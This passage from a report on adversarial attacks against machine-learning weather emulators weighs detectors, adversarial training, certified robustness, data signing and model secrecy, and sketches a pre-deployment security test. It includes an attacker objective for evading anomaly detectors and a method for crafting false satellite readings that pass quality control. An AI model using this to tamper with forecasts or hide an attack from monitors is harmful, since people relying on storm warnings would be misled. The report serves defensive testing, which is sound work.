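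Whether an attack stands out depends largely on what the 0.25% budget means and how many values the defender pools. A single variable has 65,160 values, so its estimated variance is typically off by 0.55%. The last two columns show the growth in variance divided by the typical error of the estimate. An attack stands out reliably only when this ratio is well above 3.

| Meaning of 0.25% | Growth in variance | One variable | Whole state |
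|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation relative to the background error | 0.0006% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Growth in the variance of the total noise | 0.25% | 0.5 | 4 |
| Growth in the standard deviation of the total noise | 0.5% | 0.9 | 8 |

A real service would do worse than the last column indicates. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so five million values contain much less independent information than the formula assumes. The service would also have to know the normal variance, which changes with the weather and the available observations, to within about 0.1%.

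However, the ideal defender in the GenCast study is not the strongest possible, because it tests the global variance, which is a crude measure. An attacker who put the whole budget into 100 grid points would barely change the global variance, but would raise the variance at those points by about 160%, if the budget refers to growth in total variance. With some 80 values per point, a regional test could estimate the local variance to within about 2% and would easily detect the increase.

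Mahendran and colleagues suggest monitoring the input with general tests for a change in distribution, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For this attack, it would be weaker than the chi-square test. A 0.25% increase in the variance of normally distributed noise produces a gap of only 0.0003, but with five million values, the gap must be about 0.0006 to reach a conventional significance threshold.

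Checking physical consistency, such as whether winds balance pressure differences, looks more promising. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that such checks might detect their attack, which was not required to obey physical relations. But real measurements also violate these relations slightly, and a detector that looks for anything unusual may flag genuine extreme weather.

An attacker could also adapt by making the changes more natural, as Ueyama and colleagues did with their rain interventions. Data assimilation would similarly make false observations look more natural. A consistency check would therefore work best against someone who edits the finished grid carelessly.

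### Detectors tested on altered data

In the FABLE study, Deng and colleagues tried three standard anomaly detectors on altered temperature inputs for their version of FourCastNet. They first split each input into coarse and fine components and calculated summary statistics for each component. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main patterns in normal data and measures how much of a new input those patterns do not explain. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that can be separated from the rest in few splits. The local outlier factor flags inputs whose neighbourhoods are sparser than those of their nearest neighbours.

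The study reports precision (the share of alarms that were correct) but no false-alarm rate. The last column below is an estimate of that rate from the precision and detection figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and altered inputs.

| Detector | FABLE inputs detected | Random-noise inputs detected | Precision for FABLE | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 7% | 100% | 66% | 3% |
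| Isolation forest | 95% | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| Local outlier factor | 53% | 100% | 64% | 30% |

Deng and colleagues recommend more sophisticated techniques such as the isolation forest, which has a 95% detection rate. That rate is much less impressive if the method also flags half of all clean inputs, because a service with two initial states a day would then get an average of one false alarm a day. PCA would raise only about 22 false alarms a year, but it would miss 93% of the attacks.

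The study of cyclone tracks includes a more careful test. Deng and colleagues fitted a PCA detector to clean GraphCast inputs from 285 tropical cyclones, leaving out any within seven days of a test case. The detector's score is the average unexplained error across 11 groups of variables, with each group's error divided by its normal size. The team set alarm thresholds that 5%, 2% or 1% of the clean inputs would exceed.

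They also built a version using examples of the attack. It gives more weight to the variables that the attack disturbs most, relative to their normal variation. The team learned the weights from nine cyclones and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the test case once.

| Expected false-alarm rate | False alarms a year at four states a day | Standard detector | Detector trained on the attack |
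|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 30% | 80% |
| 2% | 29 | 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 15 | 0% | 0% |

The standard detector caught every input altered by the older ALA attack at all three settings. Training on examples clearly helped with the new attack, but not at the strictest setting, which would still produce more than one false alarm a month. With only ten cases, eight detections are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. None of the ten clean inputs set off an alarm, but that could happen even with a false-alarm rate of 25%.

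Both studies assume that the attacker ignores the detector. Someone who knew how it worked could add its score S to the quantity that the attack reduces:

minimise D( f(X + δ), Y ) + κ · S(X + δ)

The weight κ sets how much priority the attacker gives to staying hidden. A PCA score has a simple gradient, so including it in the attacker's objective would add little computation. Until researchers test such an attack, the 80% detection rate applies only to an attacker who has not adapted to the defence.

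Against data poisoning, the safeguard that Chichifoi and colleagues tested in joint training gave mixed results.

### Comparing forecasts from different models

A service could also check the emulator's forecast against a physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues consider limiting this check to forecasts of extreme weather, which would preserve most of the computing time the emulator saves. They reject the idea because an attack that hides a storm would not trigger the check, and because the emulator may be right when the two models disagree about a storm. Emulators have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier than physics-based models.

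The first objection does not apply if both models always run, as they do at ECMWF and NOAA. The second is weaker than it seems, because forecasters can limit an attack's effects without proving that it happened. Suppose a service pools two ensembles of equal size, one from an emulator and one from a physics-based model. If an attack puts a false storm into every emulator forecast but does not affect the physics-based ones, the pooled forecast gives the storm a probability of 50%, compared with 100% from the emulator alone. If an attack hides a real storm from the emulator, the pooled forecast can still give it a probability of up to 50%, which few services would ignore.

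This protection works against perturbations that exploit errors in the network, but may fail where the atmosphere itself is sensitive to them. It also requires a service to keep paying for its physics-based model after the emulator has become more accurate than that model.

A defence that runs several emulators together would take less computing power. Mahendran and colleagues argue that a perturbation small enough to pass as noise may exist for one model but not for several at once. They don't test this, but the search for changes that improve both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts supports it, because those changes helped GraphCast much less than changes found for GraphCast alone. An attack on both models would probably be weaker too, but still possible.

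A defence that uses several models needs them to be different. More forecasts from one network add little, since the GenCast attack already had to shift the median of five forecasts. An attacker with the parameters of several published emulators could add their gradients together to attack them all at once, and models trained on ERA5 may share errors. Keeping one model in the group secret would help, because the attacker could not include its gradients.

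### Training a network to resist attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own network during training and teach it to give the correct answer anyway. They look for the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max D( f_θ(X + δ), Y ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Y is the weather that actually followed X, and the inner maximum is the worst error that a small perturbation can cause. Adversarial training has worked in image recognition and in one case close to weather. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), the source of the attack that FABLE's developers used for comparison, reports that it made a network that forecasts a whole region's wind power from weather maps much more robust. The training made little difference to a network that forecasts for individual wind farms, because that network already resisted attacks well.

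Adversarial training would take far more computation for a global emulator. GenCast's ordinary training runs the network once per example. The Berlin attack runs it eight times in each of 50 cycles, so including the attack in training would take roughly 400 times as much computation. A weaker attack would take less, but a network that resists a weak attack may still fail against a strong one, as the comparison with AdvDM and DP-Attacker shows.

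A more basic problem is choosing the training target. Adding slight noise to a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but an atmosphere that starts from X + δ may develop differently from one that starts from X. If developers keep Y as the correct answer, they may teach the emulator to ignore small differences that matter in the real atmosphere. Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise training only on perturbations to which the model responds strongly when it should not. Finding these would require running a physics-based model from the perturbed states.

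Deng and colleagues also propose adding FABLE's altered inputs to the training data, paired with the model's original forecasts. They did not test this, and it carries the same risk. Mahendran and colleagues expect such training to smooth the network's response, which tends to make forecasts less accurate and less confident.

Even if training only partly succeeds, it could make attacks considerably easier to detect. Suppose it doubled the size of the perturbation needed to produce extreme wind. The added variance grows with the square of the size, so it would rise from 0.08% to 0.32%. Under the ideal conditions of the chi-square test, the probability of detection would then rise from about 3% to about 98%, though real conditions are much worse.

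### Mathematical guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that the other certified defences available then did not scale to the large networks used to classify photographs. Its method, randomized smoothing, runs a network many times with random noise added to the input and takes the most common answer.

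For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a storm will hit London, the guarantee is simple. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the runs gives the same answer, no perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, 2.33 for a share of 99%. R limits the total size of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

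Weather models take so many inputs that small changes to each add up to a large total perturbation. GenCast takes about ten million values. If the attacker changes each by 5% of its background error, the perturbation has a total size of 0.05 × √10,000,000, or about 158 in units of the background error. To guarantee the forecast against it with 99% agreement, the service would have to add noise to every value with a standard deviation σ of about 68 times the background error, which would leave no usable forecast.

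The required noise falls if the attacker has less freedom. If assimilation allowed only 10,000 independent patterns of change, the same calculation would give noise of about twice the normal error, which is no longer absurd but still too much for a good forecast.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extends randomized smoothing to probabilistic forecasts, though not to weather models. The review *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results suggesting that smoothed models unavoidably lose accuracy. Imgrund and colleagues state that no certifiably robust weather model is available yet, and Arif and colleagues leave formal verification to future work.

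### Protecting the data

The defences described so far assume that false data have already reached the model. A service can also try to keep false data out, and ordinary computer security is more useful for this than research on neural networks. Mahendran and colleagues recommend strict access controls and encrypted processing of satellite data. They also describe how ECMWF divides its network into security zones, so that an intruder who enters one does not automatically reach the others.

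Encryption keeps data secret, but a weather service needs authentication to detect whether anyone has altered them. This is usually a digital signature, which becomes invalid if a single value changes. A signature added on board a satellite would reveal tampering during transmission or on the ground. Signing would not reveal that someone had warmed a station's thermometer, because the station would sign the false reading. A government that falsified its own satellite's data could also give them a valid signature.

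Authentication would be particularly useful between data assimilation and the emulator, where the published evasion attacks alter the data. If the assimilation system signed each initial state and the forecasting system checked the signature, an intruder could edit the file unnoticed only by taking over one of the two systems or obtaining the signing key. Signing would block the access that the GenCast experiment simulates, with almost no effect on the forecast.

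Imgrund and colleagues go further and suggest that military and space operations use only trusted data sources, though this reduces accuracy. Among the satellites that supply data for assimilation, they count 49 from American agencies, 14 from European ones and three from Chinese ones. A European service that trusted only European satellites would lose most of these, while one that excluded only the Chinese satellites would lose three. Neither choice protects against a trusted source that someone has secretly compromised.

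A service could instead keep all the data and occasionally repeat the assimilation without one operator's observations. If an extreme forecast disappeared when one country's satellites were left out, forecasters would have a reason to examine those readings. The disappearance would not prove tampering, since a single accurate instrument may be the only one to observe a developing storm. Each repetition also takes a lot of computing, so this would suit a few high-stakes forecasts better than daily use.

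### Keeping the model secret

Withholding an emulator's parameters would prevent attackers from computing its gradients and leave them with slow, unreliable black-box methods. It would also shut out weather services that build on published models, as NOAA does, and researchers who test those models for weaknesses. Fewer people would then be looking for faults that the model may still have.

Secrecy also cannot protect GraphCast, GenCast and the published versions of AIFS, because they have already been released and cannot be withdrawn. Mahendran and colleagues recognise a trade-off between openness and security, but point out that an attacker who knows the model usually still has to break into a system to use that knowledge. They add that tools for explaining forecasts can also help attackers, because they may reveal where a small change would have a large effect on the forecast. An attacker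 can also design a perturbation that changes the forecast but leaves the explanation the same.

A compromise would be to keep only the current operational parameters private and publish them once an upgrade replaces them. Researchers would receive each model some months late, and an attacker would have to compute perturbations on the previous version. Anyone could estimate how much protection this gives by computing perturbations on one published version of AIFS and testing them on the next.

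## Should emulators pass a security test before deployment, and what would it contain?

Weather services test an emulator at length before they rely on it, but only for accuracy. A security test would measure the smallest deliberate change that would produce a false forecast.

### How services accept an emulator today

Developers usually begin with a benchmark, a shared set of past weather data and scores for comparing models. Imgrund and colleagues, who took their 2022 test data from WeatherBench 2, call it the most common benchmark for emulators. WeatherBench 2 relies largely on average errors. A newer benchmark, *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), focuses on high-impact weather.

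ECMWF chooses each version of AIFS in stages. Its developers train example models on a grid of about one degree, retrain the most promising ones at about 30 km, then validate those more rigorously and pick one, according to a presentation published by GEWEX (2026). AIFS also began running four times a day in October 2023, well over a year before it became operational (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*).

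ECMWF's *Scorecard* compares version 2 forecasts from 180 start times between January and March 2026 with those of version 1.1. It gives average errors and correlations for each region at lead times of one to ten days, and marks statistically significant differences. Users could then try the new forecasts for four weeks before the launch on 12 May, while the physics-based upgrade launched that day had a trial of almost 12 weeks (ECMWF). The next physics-based upgrade will have a six-month trial, according to ECMWF (2026), but it also completes a file format change that affects many users' software.

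NOAA follows a similar approach. Before launching AIGFS, NOAA (2025) found that it generally improved on the physics-based model, especially for cyclone tracks five to six days ahead, but was somewhat worse at forecasting cyclone intensity. In July 2026, *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (Michaud, 2026) announced an upgrade, effective that day, that addressed this weakness. *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast* (Shi, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) lists new measures designed for AI models as future work.

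The services' publications about these decisions hardly mention security. *NOAA's AI Transformation* (Redmon and Wang, 2025) includes "Reliable and Secure" among the requirements for moving an AI model into operation, but explains it as scalability and reliability. Neither NOAA's notice nor ECMWF's description of the AIFS upgrade mentions an adversarial test, though both services may run such tests without publishing them. The Met Office's FastNet is not yet operational. *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting* (Schmidt, Akila and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, lacks guidelines on most questions of this kind because the technology has developed so quickly.

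### Why good scores do not reveal the worst case

An average can hide a disastrous local error. Suppose an attack created a false hurricane in one of 180 test forecasts by adding 30 metres per second to the wind error at the six grid points around London. If the typical wind error elsewhere is 3 metres per second and every grid point counts equally, this would raise that forecast's root mean square error by about 0.5% and that of the whole set by less than 0.01%.

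Scores can also fail to reflect whether a forecast makes physical sense. AIFS v2 represents the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, much more realistically than its predecessor. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that such improvements did not lead directly to better scores. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) found that, among three ocean models, a low average error could coexist with blurred eddies and physically inconsistent variables. Errors were generally larger for extreme values.

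Good scores on one set of inputs do not guarantee good scores on slightly different ones. Clare and colleagues report that the new analyses that made three fine-tuned emulators less accurate in early 2026 also increased the old AIFS's near-ground temperature errors by up to 20%. ECMWF found this because it knew that the analyses were about to change, but it would get no such warning of an attack.

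Adding random noise to the input does not solve the problem, because random changes mostly cancel one another. If the model responds linearly, the worst perturbation typically has √n times the effect of random noise of the same size, where n is the number of independent values. Even if data assimilation removed so many patterns that n was only 10,000, random noise would typically have a hundredth of the attack's effect. To reach a tenth of it, a random draw would have to lie ten standard deviations from the mean, which happens about once in 10²³ trials. Noise tests show how ordinary measurement error affects an emulator, but no practical number of them would find the perturbation that an attacker calculates.

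Small differences can change the real weather, so a security test cannot simply require the forecast to stay the same when its inputs change slightly. Schmidt and colleagues call robustness desirable only as long as the model can still capture unstable weather.

### Arguments for and against testing first

Imgrund and colleagues argue that services should delay large-scale deployment unless they can fully trust their data sources. They cite the lack of certifiably robust weather models and the low detection rates in their own statistical test. Their milder recommendation is that developers systematically test future emulators against attacks such as theirs. They don't expect this testing to remove the risk, but it could force an attacker to use more noise, which would be easier to detect.

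Their evidence supports the milder recommendation much better than it supports a delay. Any forecasting service that used only fully trusted sources would lose a large part of its data, and physics-based models use the same observations. A delay would therefore make forecasts safer only if physics-based models are much harder to manipulate than emulators, and nobody has measured this at the perturbation sizes in the GenCast study. ECMWF had also put AIFS into operation before the call for a delay.

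Delay would also have withheld better forecasts from the public. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS's medium-range errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables. Clare and colleagues report that version 2 also reduces wave-height errors by around 10%. These figures do not measure the lives or money that better forecasts save, but they are a strong argument against a long moratorium.

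The attacks in a security test should fit into the existing trial phase, which lasted four weeks for AIFS v2, even at the emulator's final grid resolution. At the speed of the 12-hour attacks that Ueyama and colleagues ran, a two-day attack would take about a minute, and the 1,500 attacks in the main GenCast experiment would take about a day on similar hardware. A finer grid would take longer, and checking the results with full ensembles would add more time.

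No attack on an operational emulator is known, which critics of a test can also cite. That is a good reason to limit the resources a test requires, but not to skip it, because ECMWF's first emulator became operational only in February 2025 and a successful attack could look like an ordinary bad forecast.

A stronger objection is that the attack is difficult to carry out through a satellite. A service with little money for security should first protect its data and systems, which also prevents simpler sabotage. But only a test on the emulator itself would show how much damage an insider could do by editing the initial state.

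The strongest reason to test before release is that a service cannot take back a published model. ECMWF has released AIFS v2 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where anyone can download it and search for weaknesses. If developers search first, they can still change the model. Published attacks are not a substitute for this testing, because researchers attacked GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet rather than AIFS. Those results are more relevant to NOAA's emulator, which is a fine-tuned GraphCast, but nobody has publicly tested the operational version.

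The arguments support testing each emulator version before release and publishing the results, but not yet setting a fixed pass mark. Nobody knows how large a perturbation a good emulator should withstand, because the real atmosphere is also sensitive to small changes. A service could begin by requiring that a new version be no more vulnerable to attack than the one it replaces. ECMWF's scorecard already compares new versions with old ones. Stricter rules would make sense for forecasts that reach the public without a check by a physics-based model or a meteorologist.

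### What the rules require

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained parts of a model, and inputs designed to cause a mistake. This would cover every attack on an emulator described so far, but the article does not prescribe a particular test.

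Weather services will probably not have to comply with the Act. In their white paper for ECMWF, Mahendran and colleagues write that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. Schmidt, Akila and colleagues state that data-driven weather systems are not high-risk. The sovereignty argument applies better to official warnings than to a private company's forecasts. The Act also classifies systems by their use, so a company that builds a forecast into a high-risk product could have duties that the weather service does not.

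An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed those requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Mahendran and colleagues recommend that meteorologists adopt voluntary codes of conduct that cover cybersecurity and human oversight. They also suggest red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

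A companion document, *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), gives these ideas a low priority. It sorts its advice into what developers must, should and could do.

| Measure | Priority |
|---|---|
| Compare the emulator's forecasts with those of a physics-based model | Must |
| Restrict access to data and encrypt their transmission | Must |
| Monitor incoming data for attacks, including checks of physical plausibility | Should |
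| Make the network more resistant to attacks, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable | Could |
| Simulate attacks in red-team exercises | Could |

A developer could follow every "must" and "should" in this table and still release an emulator that nobody has tried to attack. The guidelines may change. Destination Earth's *Ethics in AI for weather and climate prediction* reports that feedback will inform revisions and the work of an ethics group at EUMETNET, a network of European weather services.

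A White House memorandum, M-25-21, might require NOAA to test its emulators before deployment. Federal agencies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and stop using it if they cannot reduce those risks properly (OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that managing the risks includes testing before deployment. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum covers the Department of Commerce, NOAA's parent department, and Epley's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) sets out how the department plans to comply. It is unclear whether NOAA's emulators count as high-impact. A severe-weather warning plainly affects safety, but NOAA could argue that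 a forecaster who compares several models does not use any one of them as a principal basis.

Technical standards provide terms for describing attacks, but not a security test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, by the type of data, and by whether the attack happens during training or use. A tester could describe each trial in these terms, for example as an attempt to hide a cyclone while the model is in use, by an attacker who has white-box access and controls one satellite. Mahendran and colleagues write that the lack of benchmarks for evasion and poisoning pushes evaluators toward red-teaming.

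### What a test could contain

Existing studies supply most of the parts for a first benchmark. It would test the exact version that a service intends to release, including the programs that turn the forecast into products. This matters more now that AIFS ENS v2 produces tropical cyclone tracks, because Deng and colleagues have shown that an attacker can target a cyclone track as well as the weather map.

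#### Cases and perturbations

Testers would first fix a set of dates and places so that they could compare versions of the emulator. The GenCast study's 100 cities would be a reasonable starting point for testing whether an attack can make the emulator forecast false storms. The set also needs real disasters and extreme rain, chosen by a rule rather than for their fame, to test whether an attack can hide them. The dates should lie outside the training data. AIFS ENS v2 was trained on data up to 2024, so its test cases should come from 2025 or later. A second, secret set of cases would show whether developers had tuned the emulator to the public ones.

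Each case would need several perturbation budgets, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the background error for each variable. A weather service can take this error from its own assimilation system. Testers should also limit and report the largest local change.

They would then repeat the attacks with different levels of access. For white-box access, they would use the new model's own parameters. For grey-box access, they could compute perturbations on the previous version of AIFS, or on the public GraphCast in NOAA's case, and try them on the new model. Perturbations computed on an unrelated emulator would show what an attacker could do without access to either version. If the service relies on a detector, they should also try to evade it.

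Testers should also compare every attack with a control that adds random noise of the same size to the same variables and region. Because noise without spatial structure tends to fade, a second control should use differences between real short forecasts, scaled to the same size. Testers should repeat both controls several times with new samples and judge the results by the same criteria as the attack.

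#### The same input in a physics-based model

The physics-based model would run from the original state, the altered state and the controls. Testers could then calculate

shared effect = (change in the physics-based forecast) / (change in the emulator's forecast)

If an attack raised the wind by 20 metres per second in the emulator and by 15 in the physics-based model, the shared effect would be 75%, and forecasters could not rely on a disagreement between the two models to reveal the attack. A shared effect of 5% would suggest an error in the network, although it could also mean that the physics-based model had discarded an unbalanced perturbation. Running the altered state through a second emulator would help to distinguish between these explanations.

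#### Changes before data assimilation

To learn what someone with a single satellite could do, testers would alter only that satellite's readings in an isolated copy of the forecasting system. If δ is the most harmful change to the grid and K is the influence of each reading on the grid, they would look for the false readings δy that solve

minimise ‖K δy − δ‖, subject to every reading passing quality control

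They would then run the complete chain, from quality control to forecast, because K describes only small changes. This is the most demanding part of the test and needs the weather service's own software, but it would also give the best evidence of whether the danger is realistic. A service could try it on a few cases from both well-observed and poorly observed regions, and repeat it only after major changes to the assimilation system.

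#### The result to report

The main result would be the smallest perturbation that changes a warning:

ε* = smallest ‖δ‖ for which W( f(X + δ) ) ≠ W( f(X) )

f is the forecast and W is the service's rule for issuing a warning, such as a 40% probability of destructive wind. If a budget of 10% changes the warning and 5% does not, testers can try 7.5% and continue to narrow the range. They should report false warnings and hidden ones separately.

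The smallest successful perturbation found is only an upper bound on ε*. A better attack might succeed with a smaller one, as the older methods' failure to produce false rain in GenCast shows. Testers should therefore use several attack methods and keep the lowest result for each case. Reporting only the median would also be misleading. If half the cases needed a perturbation of 8% but one in ten needed only 1%, an attacker who could choose the day would wait for one of the 1% cases.

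Warnings also depend on people's decisions, which a formula can't capture. In a red-team exercise, meteorologists could receive a mixture of altered and unaltered forecasts, along with the other information they normally use, and decide whether to issue a warning. The red team could also look for ways to gain access to the data. This exercise would be too slow to repeat for every version of an emulator, but the automated attacks could be repeated each time. Repeat testing matters because NOAA wants to release improvements more flexibly than before, and every round of fine-tuning can change how an emulator responds.

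No service has published such a test as a whole. The table shows how far researchers have tried each part.

| Part of the test | Closest published work | Still untried |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed places and several budgets | Imgrund and colleagues, with 100 cities and GenCast | An operational emulator |
| Hiding extreme weather | Ueyama and colleagues, with 219 rain events | A full year of events at longer lead times |
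| Different levels of access | Ueyama and colleagues, with a few perturbations moved from GenCast to GraphCast | Transfer to a fine-tuned or upgraded version |
| Random-noise controls | Zhang and colleagues, with FourCastNet | Controls with realistic structure for a targeted attack at the same size |
| A physics-based model | Pu and colleagues, with smoothed perturbations for 12 cyclones | The unmodified perturbations from an attack |
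| Changes before assimilation | None | The entire experiment |
| Smallest change that alters a warning | Imgrund and colleagues, with a threshold for extreme weather | A real warning rule, and the decisions of forecasters |
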